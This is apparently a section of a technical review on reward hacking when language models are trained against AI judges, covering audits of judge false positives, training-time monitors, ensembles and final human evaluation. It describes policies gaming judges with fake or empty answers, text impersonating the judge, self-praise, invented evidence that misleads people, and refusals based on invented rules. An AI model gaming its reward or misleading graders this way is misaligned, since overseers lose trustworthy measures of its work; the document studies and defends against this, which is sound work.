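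Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the fake answers in Huang and colleagues' tests, but 66.8% of the empty ones in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. For judges without special training, Huang and colleagues' prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A false-positive rate therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt that was tested.

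### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the judge's errors with the policy's habits. A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure, and multiply it by the number of responses per step:

rewarded cases per step = responses per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

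If each training step samples 256 responses, and the policy writes one pattern in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 69% of the time, the policy collects about 256 × 0.02 × 0.69 = 3.5 rewards per step for that pattern. If the policy writes another pattern in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 86% of the time, the policy collects about 256 × 0.005 × 0.86 = 1.1. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second.

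Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy, math problems with whole-number answers, and 14 types of fake answer taken from the two earlier studies. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses matched any of these types, far too few for exploitation to begin in a short run. The researchers therefore taught the policy to write them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with fake ones. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. This changed how often the policy wrote each type while a judge's false-positive rate for that type stayed the same.

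The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. Four judges were used to train three starting versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems (24 runs), and the other three were used on hard problems only (9 runs). The remaining three runs used a policy without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps with 256 responses per step, and the judge was the only source of reward. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that type rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

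Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's false-positive rate and its rate of use by the starting policy. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest rate of use in two. In five runs, it had the highest value on neither rate.

False-positive rates alone did nearly as well as exposure at a broader task, telling patterns that the policy exploited at some point from those it did not. For a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94% of the time. The judge's ordinary accuracy did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

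All 12 of these runs started from three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each with its own starting policy, in which planted answers made up only 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Each policy had two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. In two runs, the numbers were close to those in the example above. The policy wrote the first pattern about 2.5% of the time, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. For the second pattern, the rates were about 0.6% and 86%. Both policies exploited the first pattern by step 40. In two other runs, the policy exploited the pattern it wrote less often, because the judge accepted it three times as often. The predictions from exposure, recorded before training, were correct in all six runs.

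The study also helps to explain Huang and colleagues' result. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for its base, and an empty opening on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, policies with the same starting points exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the base judge in only one, which was the only run where a pattern had high enough exposure under the base judge. A weak policy is therefore not the only possible reason why the base judge was not exploited in Huang and colleagues' work.

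Newer judges can have the same kind of flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone symbol on 85% of problems but almost nothing else on the list. A judge like this would score well on a test that averaged results across many types of fake answer.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the untrained policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. They compared twelve pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

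The cause is probably that GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group earn a reward. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted around 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, so each successful fake answer counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it would still count about twice as much.

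The gap widens when one includes the fake answers that the judge rejects. If q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts, a pattern that it accepts with probability f has an average advantage of about

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For f = 0.69, this is 1.18 on hard problems (q = 0.21) but only 0.10 on easy ones (q = 0.64). On easy problems, honest attempts earn nearly as much reward, so training does little to change the policy. The experiment doesn't fully isolate difficulty, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of two datasets.

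### Blocking one pattern

In each of four further runs, a program rejected one of the patterns. In two runs, it blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, and the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In the other two, it blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. Exposure predicted the result in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for ordinary responses, so the policy gained little from it.

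Initial exposure is also a poor predictor of what happens after the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first, although its initial exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once most responses in a group use the first pattern, the policy can improve its reward only by using a pattern that the judge accepts more often. A high false-positive rate on a pattern therefore needs fixing even if the policy seldom writes that pattern.

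### An audit procedure

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the judge's prompt, its sampling settings and the way the system extracts the final answer. Use the same ones in the audit and in training.
2. Collect fake answers of every known type: blanks and lone symbols, random text, openings with no solution, bare claims of correctness, and text that imitates instructions or a verdict. Add first sentences cut from real solutions.
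3. Run each type on about 500 training problems and record how often the judge accepts it.
4. Sample the starting policy 16 times on each of 250 problems, mainly hard ones, and count how often it writes each type. Read the wrong responses that the judge accepted, in case they include a type missing from the list.
5. Multiply the two rates and rank the patterns. Give less weight to those that the judge accepts no more often than the policy's ordinary responses.
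6. Repair the judge and repeat the audit, because another pattern may take the place of the one just blocked.

Lyu and colleagues' audits took about 12 of the study's 242 GPU-hours, on one small GPU. If a pattern appears in none of the 4,000 samples from step 4, the policy probably writes it less than 0.075% of the time, or at most 0.19 times per training step with 256 responses. In the main runs, policies exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 rewarded cases per training step. But Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per training step, so the same rate could mean six cases. Runs with more responses per step need larger audit samples, and the 1.9 threshold may not apply to them.

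To fix these errors, a developer can remove the question from the judge's prompt where the subject allows it, switch to a direct judge like xVerify, or fine-tune the judge on the answers that fooled it. In GRPO runs described by Gupta and Joshi, fine-tuning the judges reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. A new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

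Rule-based checkers also need an audit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) runs a loose and a strict version of a checker on the same altered answers and inspects those that only the loose version accepts. Stricter rules can, however, exclude legitimate formats. On 100 test answers, a strict math checker avoided all ten false positives of a popular open-source checker, but it could read only 76 of the answers, while the open-source checker could read 90.

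### What an audit can miss

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, short runs, a single kind of math problem and planted patterns. Policies can also find flaws when no pattern has been planted, as they did in the runs of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. A stronger policy may invent a type of response that nobody has listed, and the exposure of that type can't be measured in advance. This risk is greater when the judge has no reference answer and must assess a whole essay.

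An audit of the starting policy is also a poor guide to when exploitation will become common if the training setup changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs with two built-in loopholes and recorded when at least half of the responses used a loophole. Policies that cheated more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. For the same policy, the timing depended on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

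Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B model and used it to predict the timing for a 4B model under eight new setups. The typical error was 11%, versus 24% for an estimate based on five real runs of each setup. They also used the simulator to choose a problem order that let the policy train almost twice as long before cheating became dominant. The method requires a reliable detector of cheating, which is easier to build for known loopholes in code than for a judge's unknown weaknesses.

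## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

An audit can miss exploits that emerge later, so developers also have to monitor training and decide when to intervene. This is hardest when the judge has no reference answer, because it tends to accept any answer that looks plausible.

### Wrong answers that look right

In one of Wang's runs on grade-school math, a problem asked how many pictures three children drew altogether. The policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1, which reinforced the wrong sum along with the correct steps before it.

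In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the test set had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the known solution, the pass rate did not rise faster than accuracy, so the judge's rewards caused the inflation.

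Accuracy was low because Zhou had turned off the policy's reasoning, and this left room for a large gap between pass rate and accuracy. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. If a policy is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts everything, the gap is 80 points. The observed gap was 74. When the policy reasoned step by step and was right 84% of the time, the limit was 16 points and the observed gap was 9. A judge without a reference is therefore most dangerous on problems that the policy usually gets wrong. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much a policy could learn from such a judge, since even rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by only about three points.

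The outcome also varied between runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation. A single pilot run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a setup is safe.

### Ensembles of judges

An obvious remedy is to add judges from other model families and reward an answer only if all of them accept it. Zhou had several judges score the Qwen policy's wrong answers from before and after training:

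| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

The table covers the run in which the ensemble did best. Over three runs, the ensemble accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. Overlap between the judges' errors explains only part of this failure. Three judges with unrelated errors would still have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of wrong answers, because each judge accepted more than half of them on its own.

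Training against the ensemble raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A 14B judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Other evidence on ensembles is mixed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that combining reward models reduces reward hacking. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained with an ensemble of three small scalar models had a win rate of about 6%, compared with 60% for the paper's proposed method. Combining reward models can remove errors that the models don't share, but Zhou's judges had many errors in common.

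### A judge that answers first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write its answer down first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. The judge did equally well when it solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and a program compared the two, accepting 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

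The method works because an independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can therefore accept at most 7% of wrong answers. Zhou also trained the policy with rewards from the version of the judge that never sees the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy still did not rise.

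In effect, the judge writes its own reference answer, so it must be good at the task. On a problem it can't solve, it will usually reject a correct response, and the policy can't learn from its successes there. On coding problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs and compared how often a judge accepted its chosen program with how often that program passed its tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires a final answer that a program can match, so it doesn't apply to essays or medical advice, where two good responses may have little in common.

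### Judge quality and the gap between judge and policy

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on contest math, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy of 67% and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten responses included commentary that impersonated the judge or another reviewer. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the run.

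The policy exploited the judge sooner when the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its output to fewer than 50 words. But this both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap, so the result can't show which of the two led to the earlier exploitation.

Wang's 12 pairings of policy and judge help to separate the effect of the judge's initial quality from that of the gap in ability between judge and policy. He measured the depth of exploitation as the share of initially rejected errors that the judge came to accept. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, a depth of (47 − 16)/(100 − 16) = 37%. Depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial quality, which is clearly different from zero, and −0.30 with the ability gap, which is not. However, 12 pairings are too few to prove that judge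 quality is the better predictor.

Wang's results count against the gap as the main cause when the judge is at least as strong as the policy, but they hardly test a weaker judge, which is the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind. The one judge that was smaller than its policy solved almost as many problems (58.5% against 61%), and the policy exploited it about as quickly as a larger judge of similar quality. Either way, the practical measure for choosing a judge is how well it distinguishes the policy's correct responses from its incorrect ones.

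None of the 12 pairings detectably improved the policy's accuracy. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, but raised the 0.5B policy's by only 2.2, which could be due to chance. The judges may therefore not be the reason for the 0.5B policy's lack of progress.

This could easily have been missed in the training logs. With the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, which again could be due to chance. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more often. Developers who track accuracy should therefore also measure it on the policy's most likely answers to held-out problems.

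### Planting a known bias

Exploitation is harder to date when responses have no correct answer, because nobody knows exactly when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by building the flaw into the reward themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against written criteria, and a second judge checks for a planted feature:

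training reward = criteria score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either general instructions or medical questions. Each of these two datasets was paired with each of four planted features (certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format), for a total of eight runs. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six runs. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds.

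| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, compares the odds that a good response has the feature with the odds that a poor one does. If 20 of 100 good responses and 32 of 100 poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (20/80)/(32/68) = 0.53. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was already common among good responses, probably because rewards for quality then reinforced the feature as well. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that the frequency and acceptance rates measured in an audit don't capture all of the risk. A run can also look healthy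 for hundreds of steps before the policy exploits a flaw that was there from the start.

The damage showed up on only some tests. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, while a policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

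Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It sees the prompts, criteria, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs, and narrows down the step where the increase began. The best version found when exploitation began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, since a response containing self-praise may look normal unless it is compared with earlier ones. All six runs contained exploitation of a single planted bias, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise false alarms or how well it would handle several biases at once.

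### KL penalties

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, weakening the penalty makes the reward model's errors matter exponentially more. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

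Liu, Yu and colleagues found reward hacking at every KL penalty weight they tried with a direct judge. A heavier penalty might have prevented it by leaving the policy almost unchanged. The penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the policy's use of a loophole, while a strong penalty pulled the policy back towards its original behavior and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. A KL penalty can limit how fast and how far a policy changes, but developers still need another way to tell whether the changes are good.

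### Early stopping and held-out monitors

Stopping early works only if the developer knows when quality peaked, and the training reward doesn't show this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI found that the training reward peaked at or near the end of all four main runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain.

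Grading a policy during training with a second model that doesn't provide the rewards can show when its performance peaks. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini for rewards and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to separate test prompts every 20 steps. On medical questions, the score Claude gave an 8B policy peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

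The researchers treat the two scores moving in opposite directions as the warning sign and ignore the size of the gap. A monitor that is always ten points stricter than the judge produces a constant gap, so its score would still rise and fall with the judge's.

The researchers used Claude only for monitoring because it costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini for each token it reads. Suppose a run scores 1,024 rollouts per step, or 20,480 in 20 steps. Grading 1,000 test responses with Claude once in those 20 steps costs about as much as 20,000 GPT-4o-mini judgments, which nearly doubles the cost of judging. Grading 200 test responses raises it by about a fifth.

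Mahmoud and colleagues used a stricter monitor, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With gpt-oss-120b, a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so exploitation was considerably lower but did not end.

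They also found a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the grading criteria in its prompt, and the developer measures how probable those responses are without the criteria. If the average log probability per token is −0.40 with the criteria and −0.50 without them, subtracting the first from the second gives a difference of −0.10. The difference moves toward zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

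A monitor can miss the same errors as the judge, as gpt-oss-120b did when it approved refusals based on invented rules. A monitor that uses the training criteria can also inherit their flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against its starting model. Using the written criteria, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the starting model on 78%. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate and much longer. A monitor should therefore also grade some responses without the training criteria.

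*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates the decision to stop a training run, using test scores instead of the reward. In simulated runs, it caught 99% of those with reward hacking, and 98% of its alarms were correct. In real training, test scores may be noisier and the monitor can be fooled.

### Changing the judge or the reward during training

The generative reward model that MiniMax used to train M1 preferred long responses even when shorter ones were better. MiniMax tried to fix this beforehand with training data of more varied length, examples designed to expose the bias, and changes to the reward model's architecture, but these fixes often failed once policy training began. It then monitored whether responses were getting longer without better results, and recalibrated the reward model whenever they were. It also limited extreme rewards. MiniMax published no comparison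 with an uncorrected run, so its account supports monitoring during training but doesn't show how much the recalibration helped.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a change that takes less compute and doesn't alter the judge. At each step, they randomly left out 30–50% of the criteria for each prompt, using the same selection for all the rollouts in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer earns reward at every step. For the 8B policy on science questions, the monitor's average score late in training was 57 with this change and 50 without it. The score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

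Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to criticise its own solutions as well as write them. The judge read each solution with a critique, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers, and it stayed near its peak for much longer. But without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and with the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. This form of debate also took more training steps, and its advantage has so far been shown only on math. They also found that showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster exploitation than showing one, so the benefits of pairwise judging on chat may not carry over to math.

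### What to log and when to stop

A developer can log these signals at little cost compared with the run itself:

| Signal | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Score from a judge of another model family on held-out prompts | falls while the training reward rises |
| Accuracy on held-out questions with known answers | stays flat while the judge accepts more answers |
| Frequency of particular features, such as self-praise, repeated openings or text addressed to the judge | rises among high-scoring responses |
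| Length of the responses and of the judge's assessments | responses grow without better results, or assessments shrink |
| Share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward | approaches 100%, so the policy stops learning |

Response length alone is an unreliable sign of exploitation. In Zhou's experiments, exploitation made the Gemma policy's responses longer, but the wrong answers that fooled the Qwen judge became shorter. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to explain the decisions of access-control programs, a task where they could compute the correct reasons exactly. One faulty reward, which did not penalise irrelevant reasons, reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The policy's explanations were of normal length but cited more and more features of the request. Counting whatever the reward fails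 to penalise is more useful, but developers often have to read responses to find out what that is.

The developer should fix the stopping rule before the run, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. For example, if the monitor uses 300 test prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, its average score has a standard error of 0.3/√300, or about 0.017. The developer could then pause training if the average is at least 0.05 below its best value so far on two checks in a row while the training reward is still rising. A noisier monitor would need a larger margin.

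The developer should also pause training if the monitor's score rises suddenly, since the policy may have found something that fools both judges. Someone should then read a random sample of responses alongside earlier ones to the same prompts. If the policy is exploiting the judge, the developer should repair the judge and resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common. The latest policy already uses the exploit often, so it would quickly find any variant that the repaired judge still accepts.

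## Checking that the finished policy has improved

A training run can show no warning signs and still fail to improve the policy. The final evaluation may also miss the failure, because developers usually have another language model grade the results, and that model may overrate the same responses as the judge that supplied the rewards. For example, one policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a reasoning judge scored about as high as o3 on Arena-Hard by writing text that misled the benchmark's judge.

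### A jump from 5% to 95%

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a failure of this kind by accident while comparing four mixes of rewards on four models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, 16 GRPO runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and earned a reward whenever GPT-4o judged that its answer matched the reference answer. Su tested the policies on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that none of them had trained on. GPT-4o graded this test too.

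The share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o judged correct changed little for about 400 steps, then climbed from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred more. Training on other questions is unlikely to teach a small model that many new facts, and none of the other 15 runs behaved this way.

Su exposed the problem by searching each response for the reference answer or its main words. These are the results on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions:

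| Policy | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o accepted 47 of the trained policy's 150 answers, but only about seven of those 47 contained the reference answer. The other 85% were almost certainly wrong. (Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but in the table it is a share of all 150. Su doesn't explain why the judged score here is so far below the 95% on the training curve.)

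A text search is crude because it misses correct answers in different words and accepts a response that names the right answer among several wrong ones. But it takes almost no compute, and it doesn't share a language model's preferences. Running the judge again would not have helped, because in five repeats its score for the policy stayed between 32% and 34%, and it gave at least 95% of the answers the same grade every time.

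The policy had learned to format its responses with headings, bold text, bullet points and a section of "key context", which was often made up. To test whether the format alone raised the judge's scores, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to other policies' answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. However, GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers while rewriting them, so a second text search on the rewritten answers would make this evidence stronger.

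Su then replaced the judge's long grading prompt with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem in many further runs. Only one of the first 16 runs had failed, so a few clean runs would be weak evidence that the change worked. If runs still failed at that rate, the probability of seeing no failures would fall below 5% only after 47 runs.

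### Answers that mislead people

People can grade the results instead of a model, but a policy can learn to mislead them too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies on two tasks and had 45 people judge the responses without knowing which policy wrote them. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to check it. In the other, the policy wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

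| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong responses approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. People spent at least as long on the trained policies' responses as on responses from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

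The question-answering results probably overstate the risk in ordinary training. The reward models never saw the passage, and the policy saw only its opening, which seldom contained enough information to answer the question. So persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward. When other researchers reran the experiment that used the general reward model, with a newer policy model and the full passage, accuracy rose to about 70% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with people. None of these rewards came from a reasoning judge.

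### Human ratings of policies trained with judges

No published study appears to have asked people to compare a policy trained with a reasoning judge against one trained with a direct judge. Neither of the two main experiments comparing the two kinds of judge collected human ratings. A few studies have asked people to evaluate policies trained with judges that write out an assessment, but they mostly compared those policies with the policy before training.

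The most substantial check is in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a 30B Qwen3 model to propose plans for research goals taken from published papers. A frozen copy of the same model judged each plan against ten criteria drawn from the source paper, and noted which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained policy's for 70% of the goals. Length is unlikely to explain this preference, because the researchers set a strict limit after seeing plans grow in early runs. The experts judged the plans without carrying them out, so the study does not show whether the plans work.

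Weng and colleagues had three non-experts compare 150 pairs of responses from a 7B policy before and after training. By majority vote, the trained policy won 76, tied 61 and lost 13. Four language models judged the same pairs and gave it 95 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses. With ties left out, the trained policy won 85% of the pairs judged by people and 83% of those judged by models, so the main difference was that the models called fewer ties.

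The evidence is weaker when the policy is compared with another trained model. Jia and colleagues found no clear human preference between their judge-trained policy and one trained with a scalar model. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), people compared 30 pairs of research reports, each with one report from a policy trained with a Qwen3.5 judge and one from its closest competitor. The policy won 12, tied 10 and lost 8. Excluding ties, 12 wins out of 20 are compatible with a true win rate from 39% to 78%.

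### An order for the final checks

A developer can begin with the checks that take the least effort. These should all use prompts that were not used in training, and the developer should also run them on the policy from before training.

**Tasks with checkable answers** come first, because no grader's taste affects the score. For a policy trained on essays or advice, they mainly show whether training did damage. After Weng and colleagues trained a 30B policy on open-ended tasks, its score on grade-school math went from 96.4 to 96.6 and its score on hard science questions from 62.8 to 62.1. Serious harm to its reasoning is therefore unlikely, but these scores don't show whether its writing improved. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found many solutions that reached the correct result through unsound steps, so a correct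 answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

**A judge from another model family**, with a different prompt from the one used in training, can then grade the open-ended responses. It catches errors peculiar to the training judge but may miss common ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 labelled pairs. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that a group of n is worth is roughly

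n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 for these three. The correlation between frontier models from different companies was about as high as that between models from one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors within a company, so a different family is still the better choice. Small open-weight judges shared few errors with the frontier models (a correlation of 0.07), but they were right only 66% of the time.

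Model judges can also agree with each other but disagree with people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of model judges preferred the story by a reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers gave the reasoning models' stories 55% of their votes. Every judge on the panel favoured the reasoning models' stories. For the DeepSeek models, readers slightly preferred the stories by the model without reasoning, but the panel chose the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs.

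**A blind human comparison** on a sample of the same prompts shows how far to trust that judge. The developer should hide which policy wrote each response, randomise the order and allow ties. Asking about accuracy separately from overall preference, as *DEEPRUBRIC* did, also helps. People miss persuasive errors, especially under time pressure, so they need reference material and enough time to use it. Showing them the training criteria, however, makes their judgments less independent. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an annotator who saw the criteria's titles and a reference answer preferred the trained policy on 72 of 100 science questions and the starting model on six. The annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 69 of the 72 questions where both had a preference. This agreement is reassuring about GPT-4o's use of the criteria, but because the annotator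 had seen their titles, it can't show whether the criteria left something out.

**Measures of length and variety** reveal habits that a comparison of two responses can't, such as the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories. Useful measures include average length, the share of responses with the same opening, and the share with headings. In Su's failed run, 59% of the HotpotQA answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. These measures don't show whether a change is bad, and they cover only the features that someone thought to measure.

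**Reading the responses** can reveal habits that nobody had listed, such as refusals based on invented rules. It works poorly for rare failures, since a fault in 1% of responses will not appear in a random sample of 100 more than a third of the time. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check responses can be misled like anyone else, so the people checking should look up some of the facts and run some of the code.

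### How many comparisons are enough

When a second judge compared 80 pairs of stories from Raychev and colleagues' policies, it chose the direct judge's policy 42 times, or 52.5%. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.525 × 0.475 / 80) = 0.056

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 63%. The result is compatible with a clear win for either policy, so it can't tell them apart.

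Suppose people really would prefer one policy in 55% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of telling this from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780 comparisons

With only 80, the chance is about one in seven. The number needed falls quickly as the difference grows:

| True preference rate | Comparisons needed |
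|---|---|
| 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Ties don't count towards these totals. If people call 41% of pairs a tie, as they did in Weng and colleagues' study, getting 780 decided comparisons takes about 1,300 pairs. At the $5 per comparison assumed earlier, that would cost about $6,500. Running the reasoning judge for one of Liu, Yu and colleagues' training runs would cost a little more, at the assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

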